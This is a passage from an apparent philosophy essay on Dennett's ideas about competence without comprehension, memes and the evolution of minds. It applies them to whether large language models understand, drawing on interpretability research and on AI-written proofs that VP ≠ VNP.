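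The disagreement about culture is mostly over how much of it people designed intelligently. Another of Coyne's readers reports that Dennett "freely acknowledges" in the letters that people design some inventions this way, and the book's closing summary describes a move towards "foresighted and purposeful" design. Papineau's view is much more plausible for jet engines, which nobody could have developed just by copying the planes that came back, while Dennett's is plausible for languages and old boats. It is hard to see how anyone would measure the proportion for culture as a whole.

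Coyne's own complaint was that memes explain nothing. Saying that a meme spread because it had properties that helped it spread is close to a tautology, and the interesting part is what those properties were. A reader answered with a study of some 95 features of Polynesian canoes, in which the useful features had converged while the symbolic ones varied, as one would expect from selection. The reader admitted that researchers could have found this without the word "meme", and many who study cultural evolution don't use it. *Historicizing the liberal antiracism of Cultural Evolution* reports that memetics was only one of three schools at a workshop Dennett held on cultural evolution in 2014.

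### How did one kind of mind turn into another?

Clatterbuck is more sympathetic to Dennett's approach, but she asks how evolution got from each kind of creature to the next. The Popperian creature illustrates the problem. A Skinnerian creature suffers the consequences of its mistakes, whereas a Popperian creature tests its ideas in its head, where mistakes have no such consequences. If it doesn't understand its own inner model and has no inner judge to assess the results, what selects the idea it acts on?

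Dennett (2018), in *Comment to Clatterbuck*, conceded that he had "skimped" on these transitions and sketched how feelings might determine which option a creature picks. A rat can learn from a single bad experience to avoid a food by its smell. In the earliest Popperian creatures, each option might likewise have brought on a good or bad feeling, and the creature would have dropped the ones that "smelled" wrong. This takes no understanding and is easy to fool, but it would often work better than trying each option and suffering the consequences. It is a reasonable account of how the selection could work, though Dennett didn't present it as a tested theory of what happened.

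Words raise a harder problem. On one prominent view, human language is distinctive because people can attach words to abstract relations that other primates can't represent. Clatterbuck points out that, if so, the ability to represent those relations had to come before the words, so words can't explain it. She also asks why dogs and bonobos that hear human speech all day gain so little from it.

Dennett replied that cooperation, shared attention and the first words could have developed together, each helping the others. As for other species, he thought that "maybe" something in our ancestors' social life favoured labels for things over alarm calls. This reply explains cooperation fairly well, but it doesn't explain the ability to grasp abstract relations, which much of what people mean by understanding depends on.

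### If comprehension is only more competence, what do termites lack?

Dennett wrote in the book that mindless competences add up to "ever more competent—and hence comprehending—systems". The word "hence" is a problem because, if comprehension is just a lot of competence, "competence without comprehension" seems to mean competence without some further competence, which is true of everybody.

The best answer is that comprehension consists of particular competences, organised in the right way. A house is nothing but its materials, but a heap of bricks isn't a house. Dennett similarly pointed out that a thing can be red although none of its atoms has any colour. To judge from his examples, the competences that matter include representing one's reasons, explaining them to others and improving on them. Termites have none of these, as far as anyone can tell, so describing them as having "competence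 without comprehension" is a definite claim about what they lack. On this view, the phrase is also incomplete unless it specifies what isn't comprehended. A boatbuilder may understand timber very well but not why his hull stays upright, so there is no single answer to whether he "comprehends".

In *Can memes explain the birth of comprehension?* (2019), the philosopher Paweł Grabarczyk doubts that memes could produce these further abilities. If people can acquire memes without understanding them, he asks, why should acquiring more of them lead to understanding? He also finds it unclear exactly what people copy. Some British friends visiting him in Poland saw the word "kurczaki" ("chickens") on a shop window, thought it sounded funny, and began using it for anything bizarre. They had copied the sound but not the meaning. A theory of how words made people intelligent has to explain how meaning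 gets passed on, and Grabarczyk thinks Dennett took this for granted.

He also points out that Dennett seems to contradict himself, claiming in one place that comprehension is never the source of competence and in another that acquiring some higher-level memes requires comprehension. The claims are consistent if Dennett meant that comprehension is never the *original* source. A student who understands calculus can solve problems that a student who has only memorized the rules can't, even if that understanding grew out of simpler abilities that involved no comprehension.

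Grabarczyk prefers an explanation based on the philosopher Robert Brandom's work, in which people mostly act without thinking but have to come up with reasons when others ask them why. The community judges those reasons by logic and evidence, not just by how persuasive they sound. This is more specific than saying that enough memes produce a mind, and much of it was already in Dennett's book. Lindeman reports that, for Dennett, learning a language brings people into the practice of giving and asking for reasons. But in that case, arguing with other people explains much of what Dennett credited to memes.

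### Civilisation as a termite castle

Dennett took up Seabright's comparison of a civilisation with a termite castle, and thought that the same practice, along with trust, set the civilisation apart. Seabright argues that trust on this scale is too recent to be an instinct. According to the passage that Bownds quotes, it comes from social conditions that themselves depend on trust, so people can destroy it without meaning to.

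Dennett concluded that we give up trying to understand our civilisation "at our peril". Termites don't run this risk, because their cooperation never depended on understanding the mound. In his reply to Clatterbuck, Dennett accepted that people are often "dupes or dunces" about the larger schemes they take part in, but they can at least wonder what it is all about, which he thought was far beyond any termite or neuron.

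## What do the pictures show about whether AI systems understand?

Dennett contrasted two kinds of artificial intelligence much as he contrasted Gaudí and the termites. In what he called GOFAI ("good old-fashioned AI"), programmers write out the rules, which he counted as top-down design. Trained AI gets its abilities by being adjusted automatically to fit data, which he counted as bottom-up. In a passage of his 2017 book that Bownds reproduces, he took the "dramatic progress" of machine learning as further support for Orgel's Second Rule, "Evolution is cleverer than you are."

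Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, are built bottom-up in this sense. A model contains billions of adjustable numbers, which it uses to calculate a probability for every possible next word in a text. During training, it receives a penalty of −log₂ *p*, where *p* is the probability it gave the actual next word. The penalty is 1 if *p* was a half and about 10 if *p* was one in a thousand. The training software calculates how a tiny change to each number would have affected the penalty, adjusts the numbers slightly to reduce it, and repeats this with new text a huge number of times. Engineers choose the goal and the model's general layout, but nobody writes in the rules of French grammar. The process is less blind than natural selection, because the software calculates which changes will help, but it doesn't require any understanding of the text.

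Dennett doubted that trained systems understood much. In an essay on the website of his book *Plato and the Nerd*, the computer scientist Edward Ashford Lee quotes Dennett's remark that deep learning so far "discriminates but doesn't notice". Dennett thought the data was relevant to such a system only as more "food" to "digest". He called these systems "parasitic" because they depend on human understanding. The website Philosophy Break quotes him as "not worried about humanity creating a race of super-intelligent agents". He worried that people would overestimate how much the machines comprehend and end up "prematurely ceding authority to them far beyond their competence".

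In Tufts Now's *Daniel Dennett’s Been Thinking About Thinking—and AI* (2023), Dennett said language models were "largely unanticipated, certainly by me". By then he was mostly worried about trust. He called AI systems that pass for human "counterfeit people" and thought they could destroy civilisation by leaving nobody sure whom to believe. The Tufts Daily's *Daniel Dennett calls for ethics in AI development* covers a panel that November, where he acknowledged that language models may do "wonderful things that we can't come close to doing" and said that AI was not conscious at the time. In The Spectator's *Daniel Dennett’s last interview* (2024), he dismissed the idea of conscious machines enslaving humanity with a "Yawn!" and went back to deepfakes and trust.

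These remarks don't settle whether he thought language models comprehend anything, because something can understand arithmetic without being a person or being conscious. His own theory also makes the question hard to dismiss, since he held that words and other thinking tools turn a bare brain into a mind, and language models learn from a vast written stock of them. On his account, the models might still lack any stake in what they process, or any practice in justifying their reasons to others.

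### Origins, quality and understanding

The photographs make it easy to merge three questions about a system: where its abilities came from, how good its work is, and whether it understands what it is doing. Natural selection shaped both the termites, which understand nothing about their mound, and the brain of Gaudí, who understood his church. A bottom-up origin therefore can't explain why one builder understands and the other doesn't. So the fact that a language model's abilities also arose bottom-up doesn't show that it lacks understanding.

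Designing a system from the top down doesn't guarantee that it understands anything either. One of Dennett's examples of top-down design was a lift controller, which doesn't understand lifts even though the engineer who designed it understands them and thinks of every contingency in advance.

Lee thinks Dennett counted too much software as designed the way Gaudí designed his church. He says a lift controller is a simple program, but nobody designed Wikipedia or a banking system as a whole. Programmers assemble such systems from pieces that other people wrote and revised over decades, while many alternatives died out. In the 1990s, for example, Microsoft built its own free web browser into Windows to kill off competing browsers. Dennett accepted that the sea shapes Breton fishing boats by sinking the bad ones, and Lee sees no reason to treat software differently.

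Lee is right that large software has no single designer like Gaudí. But most of the people who wrote its parts knew what those parts were for, so it is more like the church after Gaudí's death than a termite mound. Lee's point about the word "parasitic" is better. The signals a neuron receives have no meaning for it either, and it contributes to understanding only as part of a brain. Lee suggests that an AI system may similarly contribute to the thinking of the people who use it. That would make the system useful, but it wouldn't show that the system itself understands anything.

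John Wentworth, an AI alignment researcher, questioned the sorting in another way in an online discussion of Dennett's ideas. A single mutation can give a fly legs where its antennae should be, a much larger change than the tiny random ones people tend to picture in evolution. This suggests that the fly's body plan is modular, with whole parts that can appear in a new place. Programmers also build software from modules, which they can move without worrying about what is inside. Wentworth concluded that evolution and engineering arrive at similar structures from very different starting points. If so, we can't infer much about how a system is organised from the fact that it was trained, and researchers have to look inside. But finding modules wouldn't be evidence that the system understands anything, since flies have them too.

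### What would understanding look like from the inside?

In *Why We Care About Understanding*, the philosophers Matthieu Queloz and Pierre Beckmann (2026) start by explaining why people have the concept of understanding. We often have to decide whether to rely on someone before we have seen much of their work, and a good record may only reflect easy conditions. So we look for understanding as a sign of "robust competence", competence that holds up in unfamiliar conditions. Queloz and Beckmann define understanding as having an inner model of how the parts of a subject are connected, which can be used to predict new cases.

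Robust competence can also come from something other than understanding. Queloz and Beckmann give the example of Achilles, who owed his success in battle mostly to strength and reflexes. Similarly, Turner's termites rebuilt a mound after he scraped it away, though nothing suggests that any of them has a model of a mound.

Their account links inner models to compression. Let *L*(*M*) be the number of bits it takes to write down a model *M*, and *L*(*D*|*M*) the number of further bits it takes to record data *D* with the model's help. The model compresses the data if *L*(*M*) + *L*(*D*|*M*) < *L*(*D*). Recording an outcome takes −log₂ *P* bits if the model gave it probability *P*, so good predictions make for short records. Suppose someone notes every hour whether it is raining. Without a model, this takes 24 bits a day. With a model that always gave 90% probability to what happened, it would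 take under 4, and after enough days the total number of bits saved would exceed the length of the model.

Compression alone isn't enough for understanding, though. A stenographer could shorten Tycho Brahe's tables of planetary positions by abbreviating their words and learn nothing about planets, whereas Kepler shortened them by finding the laws that planets follow. So the question for a language model is whether it has captured only patterns among words or also patterns in the things the words describe.

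People need models that are simple enough to remember, show to others and teach. A system that only has to predict does not need such simple models, so Queloz and Beckmann expect it to develop "opaque understanding", which allows good predictions but is too complicated for anyone to follow. If the system could not represent its own reasons, this would fall short of what Dennett meant by comprehension, though it would still be far more than a termite has.

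### What researchers have found inside models

Researchers can record and alter a language model's internal activity in a way that nobody can with a living brain. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (Beckmann and Queloz, 2025) reviews the findings of this work, which is known as mechanistic interpretability. One of its main examples is a pattern of activity in Claude 3 Sonnet, a model made by Anthropic, that corresponds to the Golden Gate Bridge. The pattern appears in response to pictures of the bridge and descriptions of it in different languages, and is strongest only when the bridge itself is the subject. When researchers raised the pattern to ten times its usual maximum and asked the model what its physical form was, it replied that it was the Golden Gate Bridge. This shows that the pattern affects what the model writes.

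There is also evidence that models can keep track of a changing situation. Gupta and Pruthi (2025), in *Beyond World Models*, describe a language model that Li and colleagues trained to play the board game Othello. The team could read the state of the board after each move from the model's internal activity. Beckmann and Queloz add "grokking", in which a network seems only to memorise examples for a long time, then abruptly starts getting new ones right. Its internal complexity usually falls as this happens, which is hard to explain if the network only stores and matches what it has seen.

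This evidence makes it hard to argue that language models are just tables of word frequencies, but it doesn't show that they use an inner model for any particular task. Beckmann and Queloz stress that more sophisticated mechanisms exist alongside shallow shortcuts, and that either kind may produce a given answer. Gupta and Pruthi cite research suggesting that some apparent inner models are really collections of rules of thumb.

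Gupta and Pruthi also doubt that keeping track of a situation amounts to understanding it. They use Douglas Hofstadter's thought experiment about a computer made of dominoes that tests whether numbers are prime. Someone enters 641, and one particular domino never falls. An observer who had followed every domino could correctly say that none of its neighbours fell either, but that leaves out the relevant explanation, which is that 641 is prime.

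They conclude only that a model of the dominoes isn't sufficient for understanding, not that AI systems can't understand. Queloz and Beckmann can accept this, because on their account understanding is deeper when the inner model is simpler and covers more cases. For example, someone who knows that the dominoes test for primes can predict the result for any number without following the individual dominoes.

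*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) notes that interpretability methods mostly look for things people can describe, and that some of a model's computations may have no faithful description in ordinary language. If a model's understanding depends on such computations, these methods may miss it.

### Do current models understand?

In 2023, sceptics relied heavily on the brittleness of AI systems. In a passage that Queloz and Beckmann quote, the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell and her colleague David Krakauer wrote that the systems' unpredictable errors and poor generalisation were "key indicators of their lack of understanding". This reasoning was sensible, because someone whose competence collapses when a problem changes slightly probably never grasped the subject.

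The systems have changed since then. In *Six misconceptions about large language models*, the psychologist Zhicheng Lin (2026) cites a system that searches and combines scientific papers, which answered specialist questions with 85.2% precision. Experts with PhD-level training reached 73.8%, with full internet access and up to a week for each set of questions. Another system, AlphaEvolve, matched the best known solutions to most of 67 mathematical problems and improved on several. AI systems still make strange mistakes, which count against understanding where they occur. But AI no longer generally fails on new problems, so a sceptic now has to show that a particular system is brittle in a particular subject.

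Mitchell's more recent doubts are mainly about measurement. In Quanta Magazine's *Are We Thinking Correctly About AI Intelligence?* (2026), she describes AI as an "alien intelligence" that works by non-human mechanisms, and argues that we lack adequate ways to test it. She recommends borrowing methods from psychologists who study babies and animals. One of her warnings is about Clever Hans, a horse in the early 1900s that seemed to do arithmetic by tapping out answers with his hoof. He was actually responding to small, unintended movements by his questioners, and he failed when they didn't know the answer.

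Tests can also underestimate ability. As *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) points out, a child may fail a test about other people's false beliefs because she doesn't understand the wording. A language model may fail the same test because it can't answer in the required format, even though it gives the right answer a higher probability than the wrong one.

Lin takes a middle position. He grants current models "substantial functional understanding in bounded domains", meaning roughly that they can use information appropriately across tasks. He denies that they have human-like understanding, because they have no body, don't keep learning after training and lack a stable inner state. The distinction is useful, but "functional understanding" is very close to competence, so Dennett could have accepted that models have it and still asked whether they comprehend anything.

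The blogger Andy Masley (2026) goes further in *Why I believe current AI models can really think and understand*, arguing that thinking and understanding mostly don't depend on consciousness and that current models seem to have everything they require. He thinks most leading theories of the mind support these claims, or at least make them too likely to dismiss. But he doesn't claim that models have experiences or minds like ours. He says that he can still think even though he can't think the way Einstein could.

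Masley and Mitchell therefore disagree less than it first appears, since Masley can accept that models don't think as people do. They differ more over how much the existing evidence shows. Masley also complains that people who deny that AI can think often infer that it will never discover anything new. Dennett's argument shows why this doesn't follow. Natural selection produced eyes and wings without understanding anything, so AI might make discoveries even if it lacks understanding.

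### An AI-written proof

On 23 November 2026, Anthropic and then OpenAI released AI-written proofs that VP ≠ VNP, as the computer scientist Scott Aaronson reported in his blog post *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*. The problem had been open since the late 1970s. It concerns two quantities calculated from a square table of numbers. For a table with *a* and *b* in the top row and *c* and *d* in the bottom row, the determinant is *ad* − *bc* and the permanent is *ad* + *bc*. For larger tables, both add up all the products that take one number from each row and each column, but the determinant gives half of them a minus sign.

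A table with 20 rows has about 2.4 billion billion of these products. The minus signs allow a shortcut, so a computer can find the determinant in roughly 20³, or 8,000, steps. The new proofs show that the permanent has no comparable shortcut, because the number of additions and multiplications it requires grows faster than any fixed power of the number of rows.

Both proofs have versions for Lean, a program that checks whether each step follows logically from earlier ones. Lean can do this without understanding what a permanent is or why anyone would care about it, much as Turing's machine could do sums without knowing what arithmetic was.

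The theorem is therefore true, and the AI systems can't have remembered a proof, because nobody had one. They can't have found it by trying steps at random either. Even with only ten options at each step, an argument of a hundred steps would have 10¹⁰⁰ versions. So the systems must have been very good at choosing promising steps. But we can't tell from the finished proof whether this skill came from a grasp of the subject or from many narrower tricks combined with a long search. Lin describes AI systems that make mathematical discoveries by generating candidates and letting an automatic evaluator select among them, a little as the sea selected among the Breton boats.

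Mathematicians have long distinguished between checking a proof and understanding it. Gupta and Pruthi quote Henri Poincaré's observation that most people also want to know why the steps "are linked together in one order rather than in another". Their example is Don Zagier's 1990 one-sentence proof that any prime number *p* that is one more than a multiple of four is the sum of two squares. Zagier looked at the positive whole-number solutions of *x*² + 4*yz* = *p*. For 13, the solutions (*x*, *y*, *z*) are (1, 1, 3), (1, 3, 1) and (3, 1, 1). Swapping *y* and *z* turns the first two into each other but leaves the third unchanged, which gives 13 = 3² + 2². Zagier used a much stranger rule for pairing solutions to show that the number of solutions is always odd, so the swap must leave at least one unchanged. Many mathematicians can easily verify this proof but still struggle to understand it.

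Gupta and Pruthi list some abilities that the philosopher Jeremy Avigad associates with understanding a proof, including picking out the key idea, explaining why a step was a natural one to try, and outlining the whole. Queloz and Beckmann would add answering questions about what would happen if things were different, such as where the argument breaks down for the determinant. The determinant has a shortcut, so a correct proof that the permanent has none must use something that isn't true of the determinant. The argument must also fail in arithmetic that only distinguishes odd from even, because plus one and minus one are the same there, which makes the permanent equal to the determinant. A system that understood its proof should be able to find the step that fails in each case and explain why.

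But a fluent explanation would not be enough. Queloz and Beckmann say that signs of this kind indicate understanding because it is hard, "at least for human agents", to show them consistently without an inner model. A language model has learned from an immense number of human explanations and might only be imitating them. Correct answers to new variants of the problem would be better evidence. The evidence would be stronger still if researchers could find the relevant structure inside the language model and show that changing it changed the answers.

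Lin would want to know which tools and checks each system used, and how reliably it handles related problems. Mitchell's approach would require controls against the kind of hidden help Clever Hans had. Masley would probably need the least persuading. He says many people use "thinking" to mean carrying a line of reasoning through to a new case, and the proof is an impressive example of that. Dennett's standard would also require the system to represent its reasons and improve on them, and perhaps to care whether the theorem was true.

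### How much is good work worth as evidence?

The termite castle shows that good work doesn't prove understanding, but good work can still be evidence for it. Seeing good work *W* multiplies the odds that its maker understands, *U*, by *P*(*W*|*U*)/*P*(*W*|not *U*). The termites show that *P*(*W*|not *U*) isn't zero. Good work would be no evidence at all only if the two probabilities were equal, and the termites don't show that. Suppose someone thinks there is a 20% chance that a system understands algebra, and that a proof like this one is five times as likely from a system that does. After seeing the proof, they should raise that chance to about 56%. These numbers are invented. People disagree about the real ones, and a picture of a termite mound doesn't settle that disagreement.

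The photograph gives even less support to the conclusion that AI systems understand nothing. Our reasons for denying that termites understand their mounds are that simple local responses explain so much of what they do and that there is no sign that any termite represents the mound. We don't deny it because their work is good or because they evolved. Someone who wants to say the same about a language model needs comparable evidence about that model.

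People can rely on the VP ≠ VNP result without deciding whether the AI systems understood it, because Lean checked it. Most of the work people might hand over to AI has no such check, so Dennett's warning about ceding authority matters more there. At the 2023 panel, the computer scientist Tina Eliassi-Rad described a Wisconsin judge who used an automated risk score in giving a defendant a longer prison sentence. According to The Tufts Daily, she objected that the judge was treating the software as an expert witness without cross-examining it. A lawyer can ask a human expert how she reached her conclusion and what would have changed it. These are also good questions for finding out whether an AI system understands.
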